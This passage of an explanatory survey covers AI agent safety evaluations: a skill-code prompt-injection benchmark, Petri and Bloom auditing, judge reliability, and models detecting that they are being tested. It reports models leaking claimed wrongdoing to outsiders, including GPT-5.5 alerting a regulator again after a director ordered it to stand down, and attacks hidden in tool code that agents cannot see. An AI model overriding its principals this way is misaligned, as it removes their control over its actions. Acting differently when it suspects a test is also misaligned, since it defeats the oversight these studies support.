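Fu and colleagues tested the automatically written conditions by comparing the conditions' verdicts with those of AgentDojo's own programs. The verdicts matched 95.2% of the time on security and 84.5% of the time on utility. The published precision and recall imply that AgentDojo passed about 91% of the runs on utility, so a grader that passed every run would have agreed with AgentDojo more often than the generated conditions did. Correcting for chance widens the gap, with agreement of about 0.90 for security and only about 0.19 for utility. Some of the disagreement is due to AgentDojo, which often requires particular words in the final answer. Even so, a model seems much better at describing a specific forbidden effect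 than at describing everything that counts as success.

The main results show why both are needed. These are three models' scores on the 200 skill-code tasks, using the agent software OpenCode:

| Model | Conditions for completion met | Attack succeeded | Secure completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 79.0% | 34.0% | 53.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.8% | 94.5% | 3.5% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

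Secure completion is the share of completion conditions a run meets, or zero if an attack succeeds during the run. Mistral-Small would rank as the safest of the three models by attack success rate alone, but it completed none of the assigned work.

The comparison between GLM and DeepSeek is less fair than it looks because Fu and colleagues selected attacks that worked well against three models, one of which was DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Attacks hidden in tool code also reveal little about a model's judgment. They succeeded against GLM-5.2 every time in OpenCode, because an agent normally sees a tool's description and not its code. When a separate program inspected and repaired the code first, their success rate fell to 1.5%, so these tasks test the whole system around the model.

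### Scenarios without reference calls

A list of forbidden effects covers only the harms that somebody thought to include. Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, instead searches for bad behaviour in improvised conversations. A researcher writes a short seed instruction describing a situation to explore. An auditor model invents the details, plays the user, creates tools and writes their replies, while the model under test responds. A judge model then scores the transcript. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the judge in the current version can score 38 qualities, such as deception or flattery, from 1 to 10, and must cite particular messages.

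Petri has no reference for what the model should have done, so it can be used for behaviour that has no single correct form. In one study, researchers placed models in fictional organisations and gave them routine work along with evidence of wrongdoing. Some models tried to report it to outsiders even when the supposed wrongdoing was putting sugar in candy. The researchers changed one feature of the scenario at a time and found that models reported less often when their instructions gave them less freedom to act.

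The scores are better for comparing models than for estimating how often a model misbehaves. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) explains that the absolute values depend on the largely arbitrary number of seeds that could provoke the behaviour. Most of the qualities measured are faults, so a model that refused every request would do well on many of them.

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) measures one named behaviour in more depth. A model studies a description of the behaviour, invents scenarios that might provoke it, acts out each scenario with the model under test, and scores the transcripts from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of transcripts that score at least 7. Gupta and colleagues used Bloom to test 16 models for four behaviours, and say the tests took only a few days to develop. They warn that it is less suitable for checking whether a task was completed.

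### How well did the judges do?

Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with a rank correlation of 0.86. Rank correlation measures whether two sets of scores put the transcripts in a similar order. It doesn't test the cut-off at 7, since a judge that gave every transcript two extra points would have the same correlation but report much more bad behaviour. Gupta and colleagues also grouped the scores into low, medium and high, and found the best agreement in the low and high groups. They had refined the judge's prompt partly on Opus 4.1's mistakes, which probably helped that model.

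Bloom also tested ten unusual habits, such as defending the moral worth of objects, by comparing a model instructed to have each habit with the same model without the instruction. Its scores clearly separated the two in nine cases. In the tenth, self-promotion, the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the instructed one. This was a fairly easy test, because the instruction used the same description of the habit that Bloom was given.

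The model that acts out the scenarios also affects the score. For a habit of becoming steadily more cheerful, the difference was only one point when GPT-5 acted out the scenarios, but about six points when other models did. A low score can therefore mean that the scenario was badly acted.

There is less evidence for Petri's judge. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, checked how well judges recognise that a model suspects a test. They annotated 65 transcripts and found that a judge did better scoring one quality at a time than scoring all of them together. But they chose only transcripts that at least one judge had flagged, so the sample cannot show how often every judge misses a suspicion. They did not validate the overall score for concerning behaviour.

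Fu and colleagues give a reason for caution about such judges. They edited transcripts without changing the agent's actions, for example by adding a false claim that everything was secure. On 25% of runs, at least one of four edits changed a model judge's security verdict. Some of these changes may be random, because they do not report how often the verdict changed when the judge assessed the same unedited transcript again.

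### Did the models notice the test?

In Bloom's tests, four of the 16 models repeatedly remarked on being tested: Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4. Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest overall score for misaligned behaviour in Petri's first results, but Anthropic cautioned that the model's speculation about being tested complicated the comparison.

For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote the seeds and added a model that sends implausible messages back to the auditor. Together, these changes reduced such remarks by a median of 47% for Claude models. A model can also suspect a test without mentioning it. Researchers therefore show the model a Petri transcript and a real one, and ask which is more realistic. If it couldn't tell them apart, it would choose the Petri transcript half the time. Ahlqvist and colleagues found much lower rates:

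| Model tested | Standard Petri | With refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

In the refined version, the auditor drafts several possible messages, and a copy of the model under test criticises them and picks the most realistic. The rate also rose, from 4.6% to 32.8% in tests for cheating on tasks, when Anthropic gave the auditor system prompts, tool definitions and code from real use. The amount of cheating did not change significantly. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* found that more natural wording alone didn't help in its sycophancy tests, where the harmful scenarios and the odd structure of the conversations revealed that they were tests.

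Making a scenario more realistic can also remove the thing it was meant to test. Anthropic found that some models seemed to behave better in Petri 2.0 because they overlooked the opportunity to misbehave, which now came later and among more routine material. In one of Ahlqvist and colleagues' standard scenarios, GPT-5.5 ran a power station's monitoring system. It discovered falsified emissions figures and sent a second alert to the regulator after a director had ordered it to stand down. In the refined version, emissions stayed within the limits and nobody ordered it to stand down, so GPT-5.5 never faced the decision that had led to its earlier score. It sent one alert through the approved channel and left the rest to management.
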